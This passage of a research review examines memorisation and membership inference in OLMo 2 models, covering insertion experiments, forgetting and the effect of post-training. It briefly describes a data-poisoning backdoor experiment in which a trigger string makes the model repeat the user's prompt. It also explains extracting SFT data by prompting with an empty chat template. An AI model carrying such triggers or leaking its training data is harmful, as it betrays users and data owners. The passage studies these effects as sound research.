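where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take 100,000 documents with a prevalence of 0.2 per cent, close to the share of chunks that the researchers replaced. There are 200 members, of which the test catches 3.8 per cent, or 7.6 on average. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,800 non-members, or 998. The precision is 7.6/1,005.6, or about 0.8 per cent, so more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents were not in the training data. At a prevalence of 5 per cent the precision is 17 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 79 per cent.

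Banaei and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, allowing 5 per cent of membership claims to be false. They identified no members this way, even when half of the tested documents were members.

### Gains in documents the model never saw

The held-out documents also became more likely. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the within-pair effect of 0.0232 for papers. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and Stack Exchange posts 0.0066. Papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, so the model probably became better at predicting papers in general.

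Technical differences between the two runs could explain part of this. For example, the treated model trained on 16 graphics processors and the twin on 256, and the runs used different code for one step of the calculation. Data order is an unlikely cause, since two of Ai2's own runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average for documents that neither had seen.

These gains can mislead an auditor whose controls come from another source. When the researchers used Stack Exchange posts as controls for 13 papers that they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. Testing more papers would not help, because the error is in the same direction for all of them.

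### Why short posts are easier to identify than papers

If an auditor uses one threshold for all documents, the arXiv papers largely determine it, because the highest-scoring non-members are papers. Posts and Wikipedia pages then have to reach a threshold that has little to do with their own scores. An auditor who knows where each document comes from can set a separate threshold for each source, which raises the share of members caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate from 3.8 to 16.5 per cent.

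| Inserted once | Pairs | Within-pair effect | AUC | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange posts | 1,000 | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training copy | 600 | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the cutoff | 1,000 | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 1,982 | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Openings of arXiv papers | 250 | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

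Training on a post raises its likelihood per token about as much as training on a paper does. But posts differ much less from one another in how their likelihood changes between the two models. If the gains of members and non-members followed normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, then

AUC = Φ(effect / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The AUC of 0.962 corresponds to a σ of about 0.010 for posts, and 0.718 to about 0.028 for papers. An effect of 0.025 is large compared with the first figure but not with the second.

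The AUC rises from 0.587 with only the first 16 tokens of each paper to 0.726 with 4,096 tokens, but the rest of the paper adds almost nothing. Using more tokens averages out the noise from individual tokens, but this noise accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in the pair differences among papers, compared with 45 per cent among the shorter documents. Most of the variation among papers is between whole papers.

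The researchers could partly correct for token noise by dividing each document's gain by its standard error:

standardised ratio = d̄ / (s / √T)

Here d̄ is the average difference between the two models over the document's tokens, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and T is the number of tokens, reduced because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. With this score, a single threshold detected 8.8 per cent of members, and a separate threshold for each source detected 31.4 per cent. When half of the tested documents were members, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each source now flagged 1,265 of the 4,832 members, along with 36 non-members. When only 5 per cent were members, it flagged about five.

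The experiment itself may have partly caused the contrast between posts and papers. Inserting so many papers could have shifted the likelihood of some much more than others, which would make papers look harder to identify than they are in ordinary training. A rerun with equal amounts of text from each source could test this.

### How a few documents identify a collection

A publisher may want to know whether a model trained on its catalogue, which is much easier to determine than whether it trained on one particular article, because variation between documents averages out. The within-pair effect is 0.71 standard deviations (0.0221/0.0309, calculated before rounding), and the standard deviation of the average of n pairs is 1/√n times that of a single pair.

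To pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the average has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a test to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the expected value has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The number of pairs needed is therefore

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

which rounds up to 13. As a check, the researchers repeatedly drew 13 of their actual pairs at random, and the test succeeded in 81 per cent of the draws. With the standardised ratio, seven pairs were enough.

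An auditor with 13 suspect documents can expect the same success only if they can pair each one with a comparable document that was certainly not in the training data, and if they have a reference model almost as good as the twin.

### What a weaker reference model costs

In a real dispute, nobody has a twin model trained on everything except the suspect documents. Banaei and colleagues therefore tried two substitutes. One was Ai2's run with seed 42069, which trained on the twin's data in a different order. The other was the checkpoint from before mid-training.

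| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same recipe, different seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

Changing the seed weakens the test only slightly, because it adds only about 12 per cent to the variance of the pair differences. Using the earlier checkpoint as the reference weakens it far more. That checkpoint lacks all of mid-training, so a document's gain over it also includes the effect of 50 billion tokens of other text, an effect that varies between documents. Tests with no reference model reach AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.57.

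The result for the other seed is probably better than most auditors could achieve, because that run used exactly the same data mixture as the twin. An auditor can train such a reference for a fully open model, but would first have to guess the mixture for an open-weight one. The experiment doesn't show how much a wrong guess would worsen the result.

### Forgetting that the final model hides

Judged only by its final state, the treated model seems to have forgotten very little. Documents inserted near the beginning were almost as detectable as those inserted near the end. Among documents inserted in the first 90 per cent of the run, the final effect rose by only 0.00036 nats for every 1,000 updates that insertion was delayed. The researchers call this trend flat to slightly increasing, but over 20,000 updates it adds up to 0.007 nats, about a third of the average effect.

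The 24 checkpoints of each run, about 1,000 updates apart, tell a different story. Before a document's insertion the within-pair effect was practically zero. It then jumped and began to fade. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the highest measured effect was 0.0843, of which 21 per cent remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, it was only 0.0217, but 82 per cent remained. The final effects are therefore almost identical:

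0.0843 × 0.21 ≈ 0.0177 and 0.0217 × 0.82 ≈ 0.0178

Documents inserted early had a stronger initial effect on the model because the learning rate was high, but more training followed to overwrite it. Both final values are below the overall average of 0.0221, so the model must have retained slightly more from documents inserted in the middle of the run.

Averaged over all insertion times, 68 per cent of the highest measured effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000. The true decline is larger, because the first checkpoint came on average 495 updates after an insertion, when some forgetting had already happened. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted whole batches into their own retraining of OLMo 2 1B and measured more often, the loss on a batch was lowest about 25 updates after the model trained on it.

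The two trends cancel only because the learning rate falls to zero in this particular way. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that, at a constant learning rate, secret codes planted later in fine-tuning left a clearly stronger trace. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a final model that it forgets nothing, or tell from the size of a trace when a document entered training.

### Repeated copies and other formats

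To test repetition, Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times.

| Copies | Within-pair effect | Effect per copy | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 | 79% |

The effect was 0.3281 at 16 copies and 0.7258 at 32, enough to make each token about twice as probable. It grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The spacing of the copies hardly mattered, as the effect was 0.0757 when all four copies of a paper fell within 1 per cent of the run.

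Most members become detectable between four and eight copies. But if only 0.2 per cent of the tested documents are members, precision at eight copies is just 13 per cent. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough. There were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies from 2 to 16, so the threshold depends on one or two held-out papers.

The experiment also tested whether an auditor needs the same version of a document that the model trained on. The researchers inserted some papers as LaTeX source, the typesetting code that produces the PDF. The effect on text taken from the PDF was about 35 per cent as large as on the source, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 10 to 53 per cent. A model can therefore show some evidence of having trained on a paper even if the auditor has it in another format.

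The first analysis of these papers failed because it compared inserted LaTeX with held-out PDF text. The twin, which had trained on neither, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84 from the format alone. An auditor has to convert the suspect documents and the controls to the same format before comparing them.

### What remains after post-training

The researchers put both models through Ai2's post-training recipe, with the same data, order and seeds. They post-trained the twin themselves so that the two models would still differ only because of the insertions and the technical details of the mid-training runs. These are the results for previously unseen documents inserted once:

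| After | Within-pair effect | Share of the mid-training effect | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| RLVR | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 | 4.7% |

The average effect fell after SFT, recovered after DPO and barely changed after RLVR. The standard deviation of the pair differences also fell after SFT, from 0.0309 to 0.0239, and rose to 0.0343 after DPO. SFT therefore seems to have compressed the differences in likelihood and DPO to have stretched them again, so the recovery in the average effect doesn't mean that DPO restored lost memories.

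After RLVR, 89 per cent of the average difference within pairs remained, but it was spread differently across documents. The correlation between a pair's difference after mid-training and its difference after RLVR was only 0.32. Stack Exchange posts became almost as hard to detect as arXiv papers. The AUC for posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. An auditor of a finished assistant therefore can't count on posts being much easier to identify than papers.

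Post-training doesn't remove the statistical evidence that a model trained on a collection of documents, so a developer can't rely on it to do so. But the researchers measured the likelihood of plain document text, without a chat template, so their figures don't show whether the assistant would reproduce any of that text for a user.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Rerunning a training stage takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to answer several questions with each rerun. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single retraining of OLMo 2 1B, including their test of whether the model could still complete deleted sequences. The run took 15 days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They kept the original model's starting weights and data order, but changed 1.8 per cent of the tokens. For comparison, they took Ai2's checkpoint from update 90,000 and trained it to the end of the same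 schedule without the experiments.

Several of the other experiments added something to the data:

- Synthetic maths problems, which made up 0.09 per cent of the tokens, raised accuracy on one-step problems from 39.2 to 99.6 per cent. On problems with 12 steps, two more than any in the training data, accuracy rose from 2.6 to 6.4 per cent.
- Benchmark questions with their answers raised the score on those questions by about one percentage point after four copies and by 19 points after 144 copies.
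- Poisoned conversations taught the model to repeat the user's prompt whenever it contained a certain string of symbols.
- Paraphrases of four invented texts taught the model new facts. Every 1,000 updates, a program measured how well the model knew the facts and adjusted the number of paraphrases to keep its progress on target.

The experiments hardly affected the model's overall performance. It scored 55.15 per cent on 10,000 benchmark questions kept out of the data, against 55.51 per cent for the comparison model.

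A shared run is only useful if the experiments don't disturb each other. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. In other words, adding the others must not change the result.

Checking fully whether the experiments interfere with one another would require the separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead trained an existing checkpoint for 100 updates, with data from one experiment replacing about 1 per cent of the tokens, and measured the outcomes of all the other experiments. They repeated this for each experiment. To see whether the test could detect interference, they first tried it on benchmarks, where training on the answers to one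 science test, ARC-Easy, raised the score on its harder companion, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments in the 1B, 7B or 13B models.

The test could not include the deletion experiment, which requires certain texts to be missing throughout training, because the checkpoint had already trained on them. The test lasts only 100 updates, so it could also miss effects that build up over a long run. And it checks for interference between experiments, such as maths problems affecting poisoning, but not between similar documents within one experiment. This second kind of interference seems to have occurred in the KTH study, with some papers affecting others.

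### Thousands of documents at once

In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) describe a single run with randomly inserted documents as a randomised trial with interference, like a vaccine trial in which vaccinating some people also protects others. Random insertion still makes the comparison between members and non-members fair on average, but the scores aren't independent because every document affects the one model that produces them all. To show that such estimates become reliable as the number of documents grows, Even and colleagues have to assume that no single document changes the model much.

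*Hubble* provides some evidence that different kinds of inserted text interfere little with each other. It inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of the same models, then trained three more 1B models, each with insertions for only one of the three risks it studied: copyright, privacy or test contamination. On its own kind of text, each of these models behaved like the model with all the insertions. This doesn't rule out interference in the KTH study, where the largest side effects occurred within one kind of text.

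The KTH estimate of 0.0221 therefore applies to a document inserted together with thousands of others, and the effect of adding one alone could be different. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single insertion by training 32 very small models, with 124 million weights each, from scratch. They inserted one 194-token passage at update 200 of 9,536, and compared models that had seen it with models that had seen another passage in the same place. After 50 more updates, the models that had seen the passage predicted it better than the others did, by 0.039 nats for one passage tested and 0.044 for a second. At the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference for either passage, although for the second they would have missed any difference smaller than 0.079 nats.

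The lasting effect in the KTH study doesn't contradict this, because the study inserted its documents during the final stage of training, when the learning rate was already falling. A document that appeared once early in pre-training may have had a much smaller lasting effect on OLMo 2 1B, since trillions of tokens followed it. Banaei and colleagues couldn't afford to rerun pre-training to test this.

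It's also uncertain how the results carry over to larger models. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that experiments on small models can't by themselves show that their results hold for larger ones. In *Hubble*, the 8B model memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1B model, so one exposure may well have a larger effect on OLMo 2 32B. Whether an auditor could then identify single documents depends on how much the gains of non-members vary in that model, which nobody has measured.

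Some choices in the KTH study probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. Every inserted document began at the start of a chunk, as it did in the later measurement, whereas ordinary training documents can begin anywhere in a chunk. The researchers also chose most of their analyses after planning the experiment, including the standardised ratio, the separate thresholds and the tests on collections. The gain over the twin was the only score they fixed in advance, and with one threshold for all sources it identified 3.8 per cent of members.

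## Does a post-trained model give back its supervised fine-tuning data?

An assistant can produce questions and answers that closely resemble its SFT examples, even when the prompt contains no question. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with OLMo 2 13B in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, and concluded that models readily repeat such data. They chose OLMo 2 because Ai2 publishes its post-training data, and used a different model for separate experiments on reinforcement learning. The resemblance is well established, but it is much less certain that the model memorised particular examples, or that it did so during SFT.

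### Prompting with an empty user turn

A chat template is a fixed layout for conversations, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins. An SFT example for OLMo 2 contains, in order, a start-of-text marker, a user marker, the question, an assistant marker and the answer. According to Barbero and colleagues, developers introduce these markers only in post-training, so the text that follows the user marker in the training data is almost always a post-training question.

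The researchers gave the model only the opening of the template. With no question to answer, the model wrote one and often answered it. Magpie, a method published in 2024, had used the same technique to produce new training data, and its developers had suspected that some of the output was data the model had already been trained on.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control every token in the input. The provider of a closed model puts the template around whatever the user types, so the method doesn't directly apply there.

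In an ordinary prefix test, by contrast, *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that placing a training prefix inside a chat template greatly lowered measured memorisation for every model and prefix length tested. The template puts an assistant marker between the prefix and its true continuation, a sequence that never occurred in training. An auditor should therefore prompt for a text in the format it had during training, which means plain text for a web page and the chat template for an SFT example.

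### Matching by meaning

Barbero and colleagues used Google's gemini-embedding-001 to embed all 939,344 SFT examples, treating each question and its answer as one text and removing the special tokens. They then embedded a million outputs from the model and found the SFT example with the highest cosine similarity to each. They counted a similarity above 0.95 as "approximate semantic memorisation", a threshold they chose by reading pairs of texts at different levels of similarity.

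For comparison, they scored 100,000 outputs by edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It gives a similarity of

1 − distance / length of the longer text

"2456" and "2356" differ in one of their four characters, so their similarity is 0.75. The researchers counted a text as memorised if this score was above 0.9, a rule they took from Google's report on Gemini 2.5.

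One output shows how far the two measures can disagree. The model wrote a multiple-choice question that asks for y in

12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y

The closest SFT example has the same question and the same correct option, 5184. But its four wrong options are different, and it introduces the explanation with "Random thoughts" where the output has "Explanation". The embedding similarity is 0.986, well above the threshold. The edit similarity is only 0.699, so by that measure the output doesn't count as memorised.

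The best evidence of copying in this pair is a set of shared formatting errors, which neither score measures separately. The explanation simplifies the expression to 12² × 6², which is 72² or 5184. In both texts, the superscripts have become ordinary digits, so 6⁴ appears as 64, and the bottom half of a fraction has moved to the end. A model that had only learned to write arithmetic questions would be very unlikely to produce the same errors. This model must have learned the explanation from some copy of the text, though not necessarily the one in the SFT data.

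### Does string matching miss most of the memorised data?

Hardly any of the outputs counted as memorised when compared with the training data by edit distance, but many more did when compared by embedding. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by a factor of ten. The ICML lay summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models* makes the stronger claim that models leak at least ten times more training data than people previously believed.

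The factor compares the number of outputs above 0.95 on one scale with the number above 0.9 on another, so changing either threshold changes the factor. String matching has missed memorised data only if the pairs above 0.95 are memorised.

Edit distance over whole examples is also an unusually weak form of string matching. In one pair, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word and gave the answer, 15000. The SFT example continues with five options and a worked solution. This extra text lowers the edit similarity to 0.43, while the embedding similarity is 0.97. Yet the two texts share 18 consecutive words, which a search of an infini-gram index would find.

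Other pairs need a comparison of meaning. For example, the model wrote a question asking which of two sentences is nonsensical, one saying that a man used petrol to put out a fire and the other that he used water. The embedding search found an SFT example with the same two sentences in a different layout. Edit distance instead picked an example about an elephant on a cupboard, because its layout was closer to that of the model's question.

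### What a similarity of 0.95 means

The pairs that Barbero and colleagues print show what different scores correspond to.

| Similarity | What the model wrote | Closest SFT example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | The price of saris after two discounts | The same question with other wrong options |
| 0.97 | Instructions for rounding to powers of 2, with four numbers | Nearly the same instructions, with nine other numbers |
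| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and outgrew her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and outgrew her sister |
| 0.95 | Five equations, introduced in different ways | Similar introductions, but all the equations are different |
| 0.94 | Friends share a pizza with 16 slices | Friends share a pizza with 24 slices |
| 0.90 | The cost of hiring a car for a week, with a mileage fee | The cost of hiring a car for six days, with insurance and a repair |
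| 0.85 | The number of days a class has for a project | The hours a professor needs to mark projects |

The question about saris has the same wording in both texts, which suggests memorisation. The model answered 324 rupees instead of the correct 342, so it seems to have recalled the question without being able to solve it. The list of equations shares only its format with its match. A model that has learned what such lists look like can write many new ones, and each will resemble some list in the data.

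*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which uses a similar embedding score, cautions that the score alone can't distinguish leaked training data from text that is merely similar in meaning. Moving the threshold won't solve this, because when Spiesberger and colleagues compared programming problems with training texts in 128,408 pairs, the share of true duplicates rose almost steadily with similarity. Any cut-off therefore admits some false matches or misses some true ones. Even a true duplicate may be a question that the model produced without recalling it from the training data.

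The size of the search makes chance matches more likely. Suppose that two separately written examples from the same sources have a similarity above 0.95 only once in ten million pairs. A new question from a model that has memorised nothing still gets compared with 939,344 examples, so the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^939,344 ≈ 9.0 per cent

Nobody has measured the real rate of chance matches, and it is probably much higher for equations from a template than for long conversations.

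The same problem affects the results on coverage. For each SFT example, Barbero and colleagues recorded the highest similarity that any of the million outputs reached. Close matches were more common for examples with similar texts in the pre-training and mid-training data, and apparently for problems that appear in the SFT data in several versions. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because repetition increases it, but an example of a very common type would also have more outputs near it by chance. As the researchers point out, coverage can only rise as the number of outputs grows, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

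Another test checked whether the template itself matters, using 1,000 outputs for each of two prompts. With only the marker that opens the text, the average similarity to the closest SFT example was 0.857. Adding the marker for the user's turn raised it to 0.892, so the template clearly steers the model towards post-training data. But both averages are well below 0.95, in a range where the printed pairs share little more than a subject, so the comparison provides little evidence about memorisation either way.

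### What the matches should be compared with

Barbero and colleagues describe the outputs as far closer to the training data than one might expect. Their paper doesn't establish how close to expect, because it includes no comparison with SFT-style examples that the model never trained on, or with a model that never trained on this dataset. Later studies have made each comparison separately, but not with the same method on OLMo 2.

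Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, compared models before and after SFT. They mainly study data poisoning, but they also trained models on clean data. They fine-tuned four open-weight assistants on 5,040 examples each and prompted each assistant to write questions on about 400 topics, with an average of 100 outputs per topic. They then used another embedding model, with a threshold of 0.85, to calculate the share of training questions that at least one output matched in meaning.

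On OpenMathInstruct-2, a mathematics dataset, this share rose from 0.24 to 4.15 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so almost all the matches appeared only after SFT. For Qwen 2.5 7B it rose from 1.28 to 2.73 per cent, so the rate before SFT was already nearly half the final one. Even before SFT, the models wrote text that closely resembled short general instructions, which averaged 12 tokens, so Furukawa and Oprea warn that matches with these instructions are harder to attribute to memorisation during SFT.

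Their comparison shows that SFT brings a model's questions closer to the dataset. It doesn't show that the model memorised particular questions, because training on other questions from the same source might have had the same effect.

Shi and colleagues compared OLMo 2's SFT examples with examples it hadn't trained on, using likelihood instead of generated text. The SFT examples came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and Aya, a multilingual set of instructions. They took the other examples from the parts of these collections that Ai2 hadn't used, and matched the two groups in vocabulary and length. The better detection methods achieved an average AUC of only 0.62 for WildChat and 0.59 for Aya.

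So these methods detect only a weak trace of a typical SFT conversation. But most of the examples in Barbero and colleagues' paper are templated exercises. Neither collection represents these, and the model may well have memorised them better.

A test can detect a single example even among near-copies. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2 with 85 passages. Training always included eight exact copies of a passage and sometimes a ninth. The test detected whether the ninth copy was present with an advantage of 0.74, where 0 means guessing. When the other eight texts had different endings, the advantage was 0.83.

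For OLMo 2's SFT data, an auditor could split the examples into two random halves, A and B, and fine-tune the same base model separately on each. Both models would learn the same general style. If s(A, B) is the share of examples in half B that the outputs of the model trained on half A match, then the effect of training on the examples themselves is

½ × [s(A, A) − s(A, B) + s(B, B) − s(B, A)]

Suppose the first model matches 12 per cent of its own half and 11 per cent of the other, and the second matches 13 per cent of its own half and 11.5 per cent of the other. The effect is the average of the two differences, 1 and 1.5, which is 1.25 percentage points. Each model matched more than a tenth of its own examples, but most of those matches would have come from learning the style of the data.

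This measures memory of the exact version if different versions of the same problem end up in both halves, and memory of the problem itself if all its versions are kept in one half. Cooper and colleagues would presumably prefer to keep the versions together, because they count near-duplicates of training text as members. The held-out half could also be used to set a threshold based on a known false-positive rate, as their Wikipedia controls were, instead of choosing one by eye.

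The experiment would take little computation by the standards of model training. Figures in *mSFT* (2026) imply that SFT took only about 0.017 per cent of the computation for OLMo 2 7B. However, halving the data could itself change what the model memorises. *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports that a small model clearly retained four-digit codes it had trained on twice when the data also contained codes repeated up to 64 times, but that the trace disappeared when every code appeared only twice.

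### Training another model on the outputs

Barbero and colleagues also asked whether the extracted text could replace the original dataset. They collected about 930,000 outputs, used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process them, and fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on the result. They repeated Ai2's SFT on the original data to check their set-up. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ai2's SFT model | Original data, repeated | Extracted data |
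|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 49.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 61.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 74.1 | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA | Facts about people and things | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 48.6 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 65.6 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
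| DROP | Reading comprehension | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The model trained on the extracted data averaged 49.7 across the eight tests, compared with 50.9 for the repeated run. The extracted set was also smaller, at 850 million tokens instead of 1.3 billion. The researchers suspect that the large drop on IFEval came from a lack of suitable examples among the outputs.

This result is impressive for anyone who wants to copy a model's abilities, but it is weak evidence of memorisation. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can work even if none of those outputs appear in the first model's training data. The table also lacks scores for the base model without any SFT. Walsh and colleagues report base-model scores of 63.7 on MMLU, 60.9 on DROP and 67.5 on GSM8K, though they used a different test set-up. On MMLU and DROP, the base model apparently had little to gain from SFT.

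A better test would separate the outputs that closely match an SFT example from those that don't, and train one model on each group, using equal amounts of data. If the model trained on the non-matching outputs did just as well, the benefit would not depend on recovering the original examples.

### At which stage did the model learn the text?

The search covered only post-training data. If the model had learned a question in mid-training, the search would still have returned the most similar SFT example, and the output would have counted as memorised SFT data.

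Such overlaps are likely in OLMo 2, since its mid-training and SFT data both draw on the instruction collection FLAN. The Math Mix also includes about 220,000 synthetic maths documents called TuluMath. Parts of the SFT data may also be on the web, since Ai2 assembled the original version of the mix partly from public datasets (*Tulu 3*, 2024). Many of the examples that Barbero and colleagues print, including the arithmetic question with its "Random thoughts", look like FLAN exercises.

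SFT is also an odd place for a model to learn questions. In pre-training and mid-training, the model learns to predict the whole text, but in SFT the loss normally covers only the answer:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The model uses the question to predict the answer but gets no direct training in predicting the question.

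Barbero and colleagues suggest that a question could become more likely by accident. Let g_A be the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of the answer fastest, and g_Q the direction for the question. A small training step of size η along g_A changes the log-likelihood of the question by about

η × (g_A · g_Q)

Suppose a model has only two weights, g_A is (2, 1) and η is 0.01. If g_Q is (1, 3), the dot product is 5 and the log-likelihood of the question rises by 0.05. If g_Q is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the log-likelihood falls by 0.01. The researchers present this as speculation and don't measure the directions in OLMo 2. For questions that were also in the mid-training data, direct training on those questions is a simpler explanation.

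Still, training on answers alone has some effect on the questions a model writes. Furukawa and Oprea tested this with two mathematics and coding datasets by counting how many training questions a model reproduced almost word for word.

| Model and dataset | Before SFT | Loss on answers only | Loss on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 0.51% | 1.19% | 1.84% |
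| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 0.36% | 0.93% | 2.31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 0.61% | 1.19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 0.61% | 1.90% |

Leaving the questions out of the loss reduced the effect of SFT by about half or more in all four cases, but didn't eliminate it. Answers often restate parts of the question, so the model could learn some of the wording from them. Details such as numbers may be harder to learn this way. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, models trained on emails with a four-digit code often memorised the code when the input didn't contain it. When the input did contain it, the models still had to write it in the answer but could copy it, and they barely memorised it.

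An auditor can trace where a text came from by searching each stage's data separately, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for benchmark problems in Olmo 3. For the arithmetic question, the auditor could search the mid-training data for an exact match to the damaged explanation. If the explanation occurs only in the SFT data, the model must have learned it in post-training. If a mid-training document also contains it and introduces it with "Explanation", as the output does, mid-training becomes the more likely source. If both stages contain the same version, the auditor can't tell from the search which one was the source.

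Checkpoints can help in that case. The auditor can apply the difference-in-differences calculation to each stage in turn, with held-out examples from the same source as controls. These figures are invented:

| Average log-likelihood per token | After pre-training | After mid-training | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples that were also in mid-training | −1.90 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| Held-out examples that were in neither | −1.90 | −1.40 | −1.25 |

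In mid-training, the SFT examples gain 0.70 and the held-out examples gain 0.50, so 0.20 of the gain comes from training on the examples themselves. In SFT, the corresponding figure is 0.05 (0.20 − 0.15). Most of what this model retains of the examples would then come from mid-training.

FLAN would allow a more direct test of SFT. The mid-training pool has more than 600 FLAN documents for every FLAN prompt in the SFT data, so an auditor could compare examples the model trained on in both stages with similar ones it trained on only in mid-training. Any extra gain during SFT would come from the repetition.

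Repeating a training stage without the suspected data is an even stronger test. In *probe based data attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used OLMo 2's post-training checkpoints to trace a harmful behaviour to DPO, then removed 30,000 suspect examples and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. An auditor could do the same for SFT by starting from the base model and leaving out the examples that the assistant seems to repeat. If the new assistant still produces them, it must have learned them before SFT or be able to compose them from the remaining data.

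A model can retain what it memorised before SFT. Most of the average effect of documents inserted into OLMo 2 1B's mid-training remained after SFT. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, likewise found that a later round of SFT didn't remove what their models had memorised, although these models, unlike OLMo 2, can fill in missing tokens in any order.

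SFT may also change when a model produces a text it has already learned. For example, a model could learn a FLAN question in mid-training and then learn in SFT that such questions follow the user marker. An auditor could test for this by measuring each question's likelihood both as plain text and after the opening of the template. If SFT raises only the likelihood inside the template, and raises it more than for held-out questions, the model probably learned the question before SFT and learned during SFT to produce it in the template.

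## What do preference tuning and reinforcement learning leave in the model?

After SFT, OLMo 2 goes through DPO and RLVR. Neither stage trains the model to predict prompts, and RLVR has no fixed answer for the model to learn, so memorisation should be rarer than in earlier stages. Most of the evidence on prompts fits this expectation. But reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and the model can memorise statements from them that no released dataset contains.

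### What the two objectives train

DPO takes a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. For each answer, it measures how much more or less probable the answer has become than under a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model:

Δ(y) = log p_model(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(y₊) − Δ(y₋)])

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, and β sets how strongly the gap counts. Only the gap between the two answers matters. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 12. The gap grows by 10 and the loss falls, yet the preferred answer is now about seven times less probable than before. DPO can therefore succeed while making its own training text harder to extract.

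In RLVR, each answer that the model writes earns a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to each question and converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The update raises the log-probability of each answer, given the question, in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

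A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, far too little to convey a text. As in SFT, training on the answer may still make the question more probable as a side effect. Training on an answer with a high advantage is also much like training on an SFT example, and it covers everything the model wrote before reaching the result.

### Evidence from preference data

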